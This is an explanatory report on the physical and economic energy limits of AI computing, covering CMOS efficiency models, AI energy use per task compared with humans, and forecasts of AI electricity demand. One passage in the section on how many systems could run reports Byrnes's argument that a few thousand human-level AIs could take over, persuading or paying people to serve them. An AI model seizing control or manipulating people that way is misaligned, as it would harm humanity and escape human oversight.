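*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) showed that the energy used by memory limits how far the energy per operation can fall, however efficient the arithmetic becomes. In most programs for ordinary processors, memory uses more energy than the processor does, so a specialised chip can bring large savings only if the memory is idle most of the time. Memory also limits speed. Chip performance has doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth only about every four. At full speed, an H100 performs about 600 8-bit operations for each number it can read from memory, and Rubin about 900. A program that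 performs fewer operations per number read leaves the arithmetic circuits idle part of the time.

Language models often have this problem when they generate text. To produce one word for one user, the chip reads each of the model's weights from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. Serving many users at once lets the chip reuse each weight, though each user may wait longer for an answer. Google's TPU 8i, designed for running models, also reduces data movement by placing the circuits that combine results from other chips next to its network circuits, so the results don't have to go to the main processor and through memory.

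### A model of the limit for present technology

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become if engineers optimised everything the technology allows. Their model uses the ordinary capacitance formula for wires, as Byrnes did, and divides the energy of one 4-bit operation between transistors and wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is the heat released each time a transistor switches, *Q*~S~, times the number of switches per operation, *N*~T~. The second term is the energy of charging and discharging the wires. It equals the capacitance per unit length of a wire, *C*~L~, times the wire's length, *L*, times the number of wires charged per operation, *N*, times the square of the voltage, *V*. Nobody knows how far engineers can improve any of these quantities, so each has a range.

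| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, with or without overhead |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | from a tenth of today's value to no improvement |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing of future transistors |
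| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V today |

The count of switches starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. Together these need 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 because designers can usually merge some of the parts. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in each cycle, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that nearly all the transistors switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten.

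The H100 has overheads of about that size. It has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. Perhaps a third of those, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800, a tenth as many.

The theoretical minimum voltage for a transistor is 0.036 volts. At that voltage, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up all the energy saved. Ho and colleagues therefore assume a minimum of 0.1 volts. Other research they cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 volts keeps leakage low and 0.3 volts drives enough current.

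The model leaves out leakage, which once looked likely to dominate chips' power use. A chip with 80 billion older, flat transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage. The same number of newer transistors, whose gates wrap around a raised fin of silicon, would lose about a hundredth of a watt.

### From ranges to a single estimate

Taking the midpoint of every range on a logarithmic scale gives 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation for the transistors and 5.5 × 10^-17 for the wires, which together would allow about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. But the true values could fall anywhere in the ranges, so Ho and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the energy, and repeats this many times. A draw between 30 and 300 switches is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000, because the uncertainty is about the order of magnitude.

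Some of the quantities may also depend on each other. For example, packing wires more closely makes them shorter but can raise their capacitance. Ho and colleagues did not know how strong these correlations were or whether they were positive or negative, so they gave each draw a random correlation. They call this method ad hoc but preferred it to assuming that the quantities were independent, which would have made the result look too certain.

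The simulation gives a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. This is about half the estimate from the middle values, because a high energy value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total energy high. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the limit lies between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16.

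To compare this limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers. The simplest multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so multiplying numbers four times as long takes 16 times as much work. Dividing the limit by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. Given the factor-of-five uncertainty in each direction, chips could become about 40 to 1,000 times as efficient as the H100.

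These numbers are for arithmetic on data that is already near the arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues model only the wires inside that unit and treat them as representative of the whole chip. Reading a 4-bit number from main memory takes about 20 pJ at today's rate, as much as Maia 200 uses for about 270 operations. At the model's limit, 20 pJ would be enough for 94,000 operations. Unless memory improves as well, few programs could reuse each number often enough to get near the limit, so a 207-fold improvement is probably too optimistic for whole systems, even if it is right for multipliers.

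The limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computation a dollar can buy. An H100 cost about 30,000 dollars in 2023, and running it at full power for five years takes about 3,000 dollars of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over that time, it could perform at most 4.7 × 10^18 16-bit operations per dollar. If chips were free, a machine at the model's limit would perform about 10^22 operations per dollar of electricity. At that electricity price, FLOP per dollar could therefore rise at most about 2,200-fold, compared with 207-fold for FLOP per joule.

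### How much headroom is left in 2026?

Comparing Rubin with the same limit gives a different answer at each precision.

| Precision | Limit (operations per joule) | H100 headroom | Rubin headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207 times | 130–170 times |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 415 times | 120–155 times |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | – | 240–310 times |

Rubin has more headroom at 4 bits than the H100 had at 16 bits, even though Rubin is the better chip. In the model, going from 16 bits to 4 raises the efficiency limit 16-fold, on the assumption that an ideal multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. In Rubin, the same change raises actual efficiency only about ninefold, because some energy uses shrink more slowly. For example, halving the length of a number only halves the energy needed to move it. If an ideal multiplier's energy use grew only in proportion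 to the number of bits, the 16-bit limit would be four times higher, and the H100's headroom would have been over 800-fold.

Efficiency would have to double 7.7 times from the H100 to reach the limit, since 2^7.7 is about 207. At 2.7 years per doubling, that would take about 21 years from 2023, or until 2044. At 40 percent a year, it would take about 16 years, until 2039. Starting from Rubin at 8 bits in 2026, the slower rate reaches the limit around 2045 and the faster one around 2041. Starting from Rubin at 4 bits gives dates two or three years later. Uncertainty about the limit matters more than the choice of chip, because changing the limit by a factor of five moves the date five to six years earlier or later.

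A constant rate followed by a sudden stop is also unlikely. Improvements usually become harder to find as a technology nears its limit, so the last few doublings could take much longer than the first. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite already projects slow progress in the basic devices. The spacing between transistor gates is projected to fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while wire capacitance stays the same and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts. In the model, these changes reduce the energy of each wire by a factor of only 1.7. Doubling efficiency every 2.7 years from 2023 to 2037 would require a 36-fold improvement, so most of it would have to come from designs that use fewer switches and wires per operation. Google has already used AI to trim the TPU 8t's energy use.

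### Six and a half orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) looks beyond CMOS. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates the ceiling for any irreversible computer in three steps:

1. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule.
2. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate calculations lose a few more, for a total of about 10.
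3. Dividing gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

Chips in 2025 reached an efficiency of about 10^13, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Based on Ho and colleagues' model, Forethought attributes about two of these to improvements within CMOS. It attributes the rest to technologies that nobody has developed yet. The estimate comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note.

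Forethought's ceiling assumes that each multiplication erases 10 bits, which allows too little for intermediate calculations. Scaling the multiplier in Ho and colleagues' model from 4 bits to 8 gives 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each AND gate produces one new bit and each adder produces two, for a total of 176. An ordinary circuit overwrites these bits when the next pair of numbers arrives, so it erases up to 176 bits per multiplication. This lowers the ceiling to about 2 × 10^18 operations per joule. To erase only 10 bits, the multiplier would have to uncompute its intermediate bits, so Forethought's ceiling for irreversible machines depends on reversible logic inside every multiplier.

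Real switches also need more than the Landauer limit to work reliably. A lecture slide titled *Where does the energy go?* puts the minimum at about 100 *kT* per switching event. By Ho and colleagues' rules, an 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors, of which 120 switch in each operation. At 100 *kT* per transistor switched, each operation uses 5 × 10^-17 joules.

| Assumption for an 8-bit operation | Operations per joule | Headroom above 10^13 |
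|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 OOM |
| 176 erasures at the Landauer limit | 2 × 10^18 | 5.3 OOM |
| 120 switches at 100 *kT*, wires free | 2 × 10^16 | 3.3 OOM |
| CMOS model, including wires | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.1 OOM |

So about one of Forethought's orders of magnitude requires reversible multipliers, and another two require switches that work near the Landauer limit. An irreversible computer with reliable switches and nearly lossless wires would have a little over 3 orders of magnitude of headroom, compared with 2 for CMOS. The third row is an engineering estimate, not a physical limit, because devices that sacrifice reliability or speed could use less than 100 *kT*.

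Some researchers give much smaller gaps because they count a different kind of operation. *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) estimated that computers of that time used only 100 to 10,000 times as much energy as a limit of about *kT* per operation, and argued that the historical rate of improvement would soon have to slow. Rubin uses 25 to 32 million *kT* for one 8-bit FLOP. Both figures can be right, because a FLOP consists of hundreds or thousands of elementary logic steps, and moving its data takes more energy.

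### Analogue, optical and superconducting chips

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to digital chips that represent bits with electric charge and keep memory separate from logic. At least three kinds of irreversible hardware fall outside it, and each would reduce a different part of the energy use.

Analogue in-memory chips are designed to reduce the energy spent moving weights. They store each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a memory cell in a grid. When the inputs are applied as voltages along the rows, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid can therefore multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the weights. This would help most when a model generates text for a few users, because a digital chip then spends about 40 pJ reading 8 bits from memory for only two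 operations.

The drawback of analogue hardware is noise, because higher precision takes more charge carriers. On Cannell's estimate, an 8-bit analogue multiplication needs about 65,000 carriers, which allows 10^15 operations per joule. That is slightly below the CMOS model's limit of 1.2 × 10^15 for digital chips at the same precision. At 4 bits, the same formula requires only 256 carriers and allows about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per joule, 50 times the digital limit. Analogue hardware therefore has a large theoretical advantage only at low precision. Real analogue chips would lose part of it, because they need converters to turn the column currents back into digital numbers. They also need a separate cell for every weight, whereas a digital chip can use the same multiplier for all of them.

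Optical links can save energy when data has to travel farther. A light signal doesn't have to charge a wire along its whole length, so the energy it needs depends mostly on the devices that send and receive it. This makes light useful for connecting chips, where electrical signals use 1 to 10 pJ per bit, but much less so for the very short wires inside a multiplier. AI companies already use light between chips. Google, for example, connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips through optical switches, though the chips still calculate with electrons.

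Superconducting circuits have almost no resistance, and their switches can use very little energy. The vortex memory that Fridman and colleagues tested used far less energy per cycle than the minimum heat per switch in the CMOS model, but a processor would also need logic, wiring and a way to exchange data with memory. Refrigeration also uses energy, so a superconducting processor at 4.2 kelvin would save electricity only if the processor itself used less than 1/71 of the energy of a CMOS chip.

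## What human-level AI costs in energy

An AI can use far more energy than a brain and still be cheap to run, because electricity costs much less than human labour. Figures published in 2025 and 2026 make it possible to compare people and machines task by task.

### Energy per task

A human brain uses about 20 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in an hour, and the whole body uses about 100. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules. *TokWatt* (Bahi 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of the energy AI models use when they run, and adjusts them all to cover the AI chips, the servers around them, and the building's cooling and power conversion. The adjusted figures exclude training, idle machines and hardware manufacturing. The table compares the paper's central values with how long the same energy would sustain a person.

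| Task | AI energy (range) | Runs a brain for | Runs a body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to an agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 Wh (41–1,200) | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| A developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 Wh (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days | 22 hours |

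The machine uses less energy than the brain on any task that would take a person longer than the time in the third column. Someone typing a 300-word answer at 40 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes, during which the brain uses 2.5 Wh, about seven times as much as the chatbot. An agent uses less energy than the brain only if its task would take a person most of a working day or longer, but it uses less than the whole body if the task would take more than an hour and a half.

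Comparing AI with the whole body is fairer than comparing it with the brain alone, because a brain needs a body to work. Even the body's 100 watts leaves out the person's computer, office and home. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), total electricity use in the European Union, including industry, averages 17,000 Wh per person per day, or about 700 watts. The table also leaves out the fuel wasted in power stations and the energy used to grow food.

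The chat figures are the most reliable. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt. Google measured this on its working servers and included idle machines and cooling. The AI chips account for only 58 percent of the total. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain what the number covers. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, calculates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models. It also finds that some widely quoted estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed that a chip serves one user at a time.

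### Why agents use so much more

An agent calls its model many times to complete one request, and each call processes everything the agent has read and written so far. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs. He typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These triggered about 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is about 2.8 million tokens per prompt. Only 0.4 percent of the tokens were new text from the model, and about 96 percent were cache reads, in which the model reuses stored results for text it has already processed.

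No AI company publishes the energy used per token, so Hausfather relied on outside estimates. One set comes from Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*: 1,950 Wh per million tokens of output, 390 per million tokens of fresh input and 39 per million cache reads. Applied to Hausfather's average prompt, these give:

| Tokens | Number | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 2.7 million | 105 Wh |
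| Fresh input | 100,000 | 39 Wh |
| Output | 11,000 | 22 Wh |
| Total | 2.8 million | 166 Wh |

Hausfather's own central estimate is 150 Wh. The least well-supported number is the energy of a cache read. Couch and Hausfather both assume it is a tenth of the energy of fresh input, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices. The total would be about 70 Wh if the true ratio were 1 percent and about 320 Wh if it were 25 percent.

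By Couch's figures, a large model uses 7 joules to write a token, or about 9 joules per word. That is close to the 8 joules per word used by the brain of a person speaking 150 words a minute, so the agent's extra energy goes mostly into rereading.

The International Energy Agency (IEA 2026) estimated agents' energy use from measurements of an open model with 70 billion parameters. A moderate task of four to six model calls took about 50 Wh with reasoning and 1.1 Wh without it. These figures cover only the GPUs. Epoch AI gives overhead factors of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and about 1.4 for cooling and power conversion at peak load, which multiply to about 2.4. The facility would then use about 120 Wh for the task with reasoning, which is close to Hausfather's figure, though the tasks were different.

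Small models need much less. *AgentStop* (2026) measured an agent running a 30-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware. Its failed attempts at real software problems used an average of 3 Wh each. The energy used per success should include failed attempts, so an agent that uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time uses 300 Wh per success. Hausfather counted prompts whether or not they achieved what he wanted, and his logs cover one heavy user. His median session used about 600 Wh, compared with 41 Wh for Couch's.

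These numbers will soon be out of date. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 percent a year, so most of that fall must have come from better models, better software and fuller use of the machines. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that people are turning to tasks that need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

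### The energy of learning

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 30 years, and the whole body uses about 26. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, took about 310,000 MWh. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours of H100 chip use by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three quarters because chips in training rarely draw their full power.

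Training Grok 4 therefore used as much energy as 59,000 human brains, or 12,000 whole bodies, use in their first 30 years. The gap is wider if the model's total includes experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training took less than a quarter of the research computing budget at each of three AI companies. If xAI was similar, developing Grok 4 used more than 1.2 million MWh. However, a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to put an energy figure on that.

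However, a company can train a model once and copy it, while every human expert has to learn from scratch. If 59,000 copies of Grok 4 are at work, training it took 5.3 MWh per copy, as much energy as a human brain uses in 30 years. If each copy drew 1 kilowatt, Cannell's estimate for a human-level agent, the copies would need 59 megawatts together, about 6% of the power of the gigawatt AI data centres that companies now build.

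Spreading the training energy over tasks gives a similar result. At 150 Wh per task, an agent needs about 2 billion tasks to use as much energy as Grok 4's training did. Over 20 billion tasks, training adds only about 16 Wh to each. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh including a share of the energy of development, roughly twice the usual figures for running the model alone. So learning is the part of intelligence at which present AI is least efficient compared with people, but the energy it uses is also the easiest to share.

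### Can an inefficient AI pay its way?

Steven Byrnes, who criticized Cannell's model of wires in detail, thought the dispute about the brain's efficiency made little difference to AI risk. He imagined a server that matches a person's abilities but draws 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times the brain's power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 2 dollars an hour, which Byrnes noted was well below his local minimum wage.

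Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point with an imaginary AI that uses 10,000 times as much energy as the mathematician John von Neumann but is smarter and thinks a thousand times faster. He argued that nobody would care about its electricity bill. Cannell answered that this machine would be rather efficient, because doing a thousand times as much thinking for 10,000 times the power takes only ten times the brain's energy per thought. The two agreed that a billionfold gap would make AI uneconomic and that a thousandfold gap would not.

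Both sides were talking mainly about electricity, which is a small part of the cost of computing. Epoch AI models a typical American AI data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and estimates its total cost at 8.5 billion dollars a year, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. At the model's average load and overhead, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost 590 million dollars at 8.34 cents each, or 7 percent of the total. Electricity's share would be about 5 percent if the chips lasted three years and 8 percent if they lasted seven.

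Electricity is also a small share of the cost of training. At the prices Epoch AI considers likely, the 310,000 MWh used to train Grok 4 would cost 25 to 62 million dollars, or 5 to 13 percent of the 490 million dollars Epoch estimates for the whole run. The share was similar for GPT-3. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a forum post that predicted AI progress would slow as chips approached the Landauer limit, estimated that training GPT-3 cost 5 million dollars, including 350,000 dollars (7 percent) for electricity.

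Customers think even less about energy. Please Engage's *I'm Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage* (2026) quotes Couch's estimate that his median day of coding uses 1,300 Wh and 15 to 20 dollars' worth of tokens. The electricity would cost about 13 cents, less than 1 percent of what the tokens cost.

Some critics of AI still quote much larger energy bills. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* repeats a claim that running ChatGPT 3.5 cost 700,000 dollars a day in energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 7 million kilowatt-hours, enough for 2.3 billion answers a day at 3 Wh each. The 3 Wh figure is an early estimate that later work put about ten times too high. OpenAI was handling 1 billion messages a day in December 2024, so the 700,000 dollars probably included the cost of the chips.

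Byrnes's 2 dollars an hour covers only electricity, which is a small share of the cost of his imaginary server. In Epoch AI's model, 20 kilowatts of computing equipment costs 170,000 dollars a year, or 19 dollars an hour. At that price, the server could still undercut a programmer or a scientist, especially since it could work all night, but not the lowest-paid workers. The same calculation gives 8,500 dollars a year for a 1-kilowatt agent, which is within Cannell's range of 5,000 to 20,000 dollars for renting the hardware.

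The table extends the calculation to other levels of efficiency. Its last column divides 5 terawatts, Cannell's upper figure for the world's electricity output, by the power each system uses.

| Power relative to the brain | Power | Electricity per hour | All computing costs per hour | Systems that 5 TW could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 W | 0.2 cents | 2 cents | 250 billion |
| 50 times | 1 kW | 10 cents | 1 dollar | 5 billion |
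| 1,000 times | 20 kW | 2 dollars | 19 dollars | 250 million |
| 1 million times | 20 MW | 2,000 dollars | 19,000 dollars | 250,000 |
| 1 billion times | 20 GW | 2 million dollars | 19 million dollars | 250 |

If human-level AI needed a million times as much power as a human brain, it would be too expensive for almost all ordinary work, though a government or a large company might still pay 19,000 dollars an hour for something no human could do. Present agents use far less power than that. Hausfather's agents used 3,000 Wh on an average day, which over an eight-hour working day is 375 watts, or about as much as 19 brains. They did not do everything a human colleague would, so this figure applies to useful assistants, not human-level AI.

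Cannell also argued that efficiency matters even when energy is cheap, because a more efficient design can run more minds or faster ones on the same budget and so will drive the inefficient design out of the market. This may well be true, but it affects which AI systems win, not whether human-level AI is affordable. Efficiency matters most in machines that carry their own energy, as Cannell noted. A 20-kilowatt computer would empty an electric car's 75-kilowatt-hour battery in under four hours, even if the car were parked.

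### How many could run at once

Cannell replied to Byrnes that humanity could run only 250 million AI systems drawing 20 kilowatts each, even if it gave them all its electricity.

His figure for the supply was generous. The world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data. That is an average of 3.6 terawatts, enough to run 180 million such systems. Primary energy, which includes the fuel burned in cars, furnaces and power stations, averages about 20 terawatts. Even if all of it could become electricity without loss, it would run only a billion systems.

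But 250 million machines could run for all 8,766 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they would supply as many hours of work as 1.1 billion people. One percent of the world's electricity, a more realistic share, would still run 1.8 million systems at 20 kilowatts each, or 36 million at 1 kilowatt.

Byrnes argued that far fewer, even 5,000 brain-equivalents, could be enough for AI to take over. He pointed out that the conquistadors were few, and that Hitler and Stalin each seized control of a large part of humanity with a single brain. One could object that both dictators depended on millions of followers, but an AI could also persuade or pay people to work for it. The total energy supply has little bearing on whether AI could reach that scale, but it matters for whether AI could grow to many times the size of the human workforce without building more power stations.

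Cannell and Byrnes also agreed that the world would run out of GPUs before it ran out of electricity to power them. By Cannell's count, Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand of its best chips a year at the time.

### The claim that energy rules out superintelligence

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in 2023. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they argue that a superintelligence built from present chips would need at least several hundred times as much power as the United States can generate. They express this in what they call the Erasi equation, for "energy requirement for artificial superintelligence":

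$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

*E*~brain~ is the power of one brain, assumed to be 12 watts. *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, and *s* is the factor by which it must surpass them. *s* is set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

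Almost everything depends on *f*, which they derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons of mouse cortex took a supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts. It needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at the same slow pace would take 2.7 gigawatts. From this they conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient as the computer.
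3. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue. Multiplying by this factor gives *f* = 2.7 × 10^13.

To surpass one person, the machine would then need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass all 8 billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, or 2 percent of the output of the sun.

The second step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the stated figure, so *f* should be about 6.5 × 10^12. This fourfold error doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap described is far larger than that.

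### Does an AI have to simulate a brain?

The serious problem is the premise behind *f*. Stiefel and Coggan accept that an AI need not copy the brain's biology, but argue that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the Blue Brain simulation calculates what happens inside the tissue. That is like modeling the ox's muscles in detail, which may take vastly more energy than pulling the cart.

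The simulation does far more arithmetic than the brain's tasks are likely to need. It ran at 1,460 trillion FLOP/s. Simulating a human brain in real time at the same level of detail would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, whereas Carlsmith thought 10^15 was probably enough for the brain's tasks. The scaled-up figure is also more than 50 times the number of bits that a 20-watt brain could erase each second at the Landauer limit. Unless the brain does most of its computing reversibly, it must perform far fewer operations than the simulation uses to describe it.

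Systems in use today provide a more direct test. If a second of human thought requires 7.8 × 10^13 joules on a computer, as the simulation implies, then the 150 Wh that an agent uses on one task is enough for about 7 billionths of a second of thought. All the energy used to train Grok 4 is enough for 14 seconds. Yet agents now plan, write and run programs, read the results and correct their own mistakes, and AI systems solve new olympiad-level mathematics problems, even though much of this work takes people hours.

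Stiefel and Coggan had already said that success in limited domains, such as producing text, is not evidence of human-equivalent intelligence. In their view, only matching the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation, would qualify. By that standard, they can say that agents that write software are still not fully intelligent. They also wrote that building a footpath took more computation than any AI of 2023 could perform, and physical work is still a fair example of something people do well. But their energy argument was meant to apply to any method, and nothing in it exempts mathematics and programming from a limit that applies to the rest of thought. More likely, useful thinking needs much less computation than simulating neurons does.

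They allow that a machine that omits the biological detail might cut power use by a factor of a thousand, but call this insufficient. However, that saving would lower their estimate for surpassing a single person to 9.7 × 10^11 watts, slightly less than the American capacity of 1.2 × 10^12 watts that they use for comparison.

Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s instead of the simulation changes the result much more. Nvidia's Rubin chip performs roughly 8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, so it would need about 125 watts to run at that rate, which makes *f* about 10.

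| Source of *f* | *f* | To surpass one person | To surpass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation, as published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| Blue Brain simulation, slip corrected | 6.5 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on a Rubin chip | 10 | 360 W | 2.9 × 10^12 W |

The last row assumes chips run at peak speed and counts only their own power. If the chips reach 20 to 70 percent of their peak and use 40 percent of the data centre's electricity, surpassing one person would take 1.3 to 4.5 kilowatts, and surpassing everyone would take 10 to 36 terawatts. Even 10 terawatts is nearly three times the world's present electricity output. On these assumptions, energy limits would prevent a machine with three times the computing capacity of all human brains together, at least until chips improve or the supply grows, but they would not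 prevent a machine more capable than any individual person, or even millions of such machines.

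## How fast the electricity supply for AI could grow

AI companies have been adding computing power much faster than chips have become more efficient, so the power that AI data centres need has roughly doubled each year. At that pace, AI would need a tenth of the world's electricity by about 2030 and all of it three or four years later. Well before then, growth would depend on how fast people, or robots, can build power stations and connect them.

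### How much power AI uses now

According to Our World in Data, AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts (GW). The IEA reports that this was 50 percent more than in 2024.

Epoch AI gives a higher figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025, because it measures capacity instead of consumption. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold by each chip's maximum power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Consumption would reach 30 GW only if the chips' owners had installed all of them and ran them at full power at the same time.

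The research firm Gartner forecasts that data centres of every kind will use 565 TWh in 2026. Conventional servers account for 195 TWh of this and cooling for another 195 TWh, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. AI servers use the other 175 TWh, up from 95 TWh in 2025, according to Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026). Adding a proportional share of the cooling brings AI's total to about 267 TWh. A second estimate, which assumes that AI's 155 TWh in 2025 grows by another 50 percent, gives 233 TWh. AI is therefore probably using about 250 TWh in 2026, an average of 28 GW, or 0.8 percent of the world's electricity.

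A few very large sites account for a growing share of the electricity supply for AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, can draw 1,037 megawatts. Cooling would add about a fifth to that. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

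The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times the present record after about 18 months, whereas the trend would give 3.5 times. Unless someone starts a larger project soon, the growth of the largest sites will slow.

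### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. AI-focused centres would use 465 TWh of that, or 53 GW on average. Ostrovsky calculates that if present trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could require 100 GW by the end of the decade. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes an earlier Epoch AI forecast that put American AI capacity at just over 50 GW.

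Part of the gap between the IEA's and Ostrovsky's forecasts comes from comparing average use with capacity. The rest comes mostly from a disagreement about bottlenecks. Ostrovsky extends the trend, while the IEA assumes that shortages of equipment and grid connections will limit growth until after 2030. For that reason, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) left the IEA's central forecast almost unchanged from 2025, even though investment had boomed since then.

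Forecasters have sharply revised their longer-range numbers. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BloombergNEF now expects American data centres to need 194 GW by 2035. Seven months earlier the firm had forecast 106 GW, already 36 percent above its April 2025 estimate. The forecast has grown 2.5-fold in 15 months, so it is a weak guide to 2035, though all the revisions were upward.

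### How many doublings are left?

The world will generate about 33,000 TWh of electricity in 2026, if last year's 31,800 TWh grows in line with demand. The number of doublings that would take AI from 250 TWh to a tenth of that is

$$\log_2 \frac{3{,}300}{250} \approx 3.7$$

Reaching all of it would take log~2~(33,000/250), or about 7.0, doublings. The starting point makes little difference, since starting from 500 TWh rather than 250 would remove exactly one doubling from each number.

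The growth rate matters much more. In the table, the world's electricity supply grows by 3.6 percent a year, the rate of demand growth that IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts for 2026.

| Growth in AI's electricity use | Reaches a tenth of world supply | Reaches all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year (recent trend in required capacity) | 2030 | 2033 |
| 50% a year (growth in actual use in 2025) | 2033 | 2039 |
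| 25% a year (implied by the IEA's forecast for 2030) | 2040 | 2052 |

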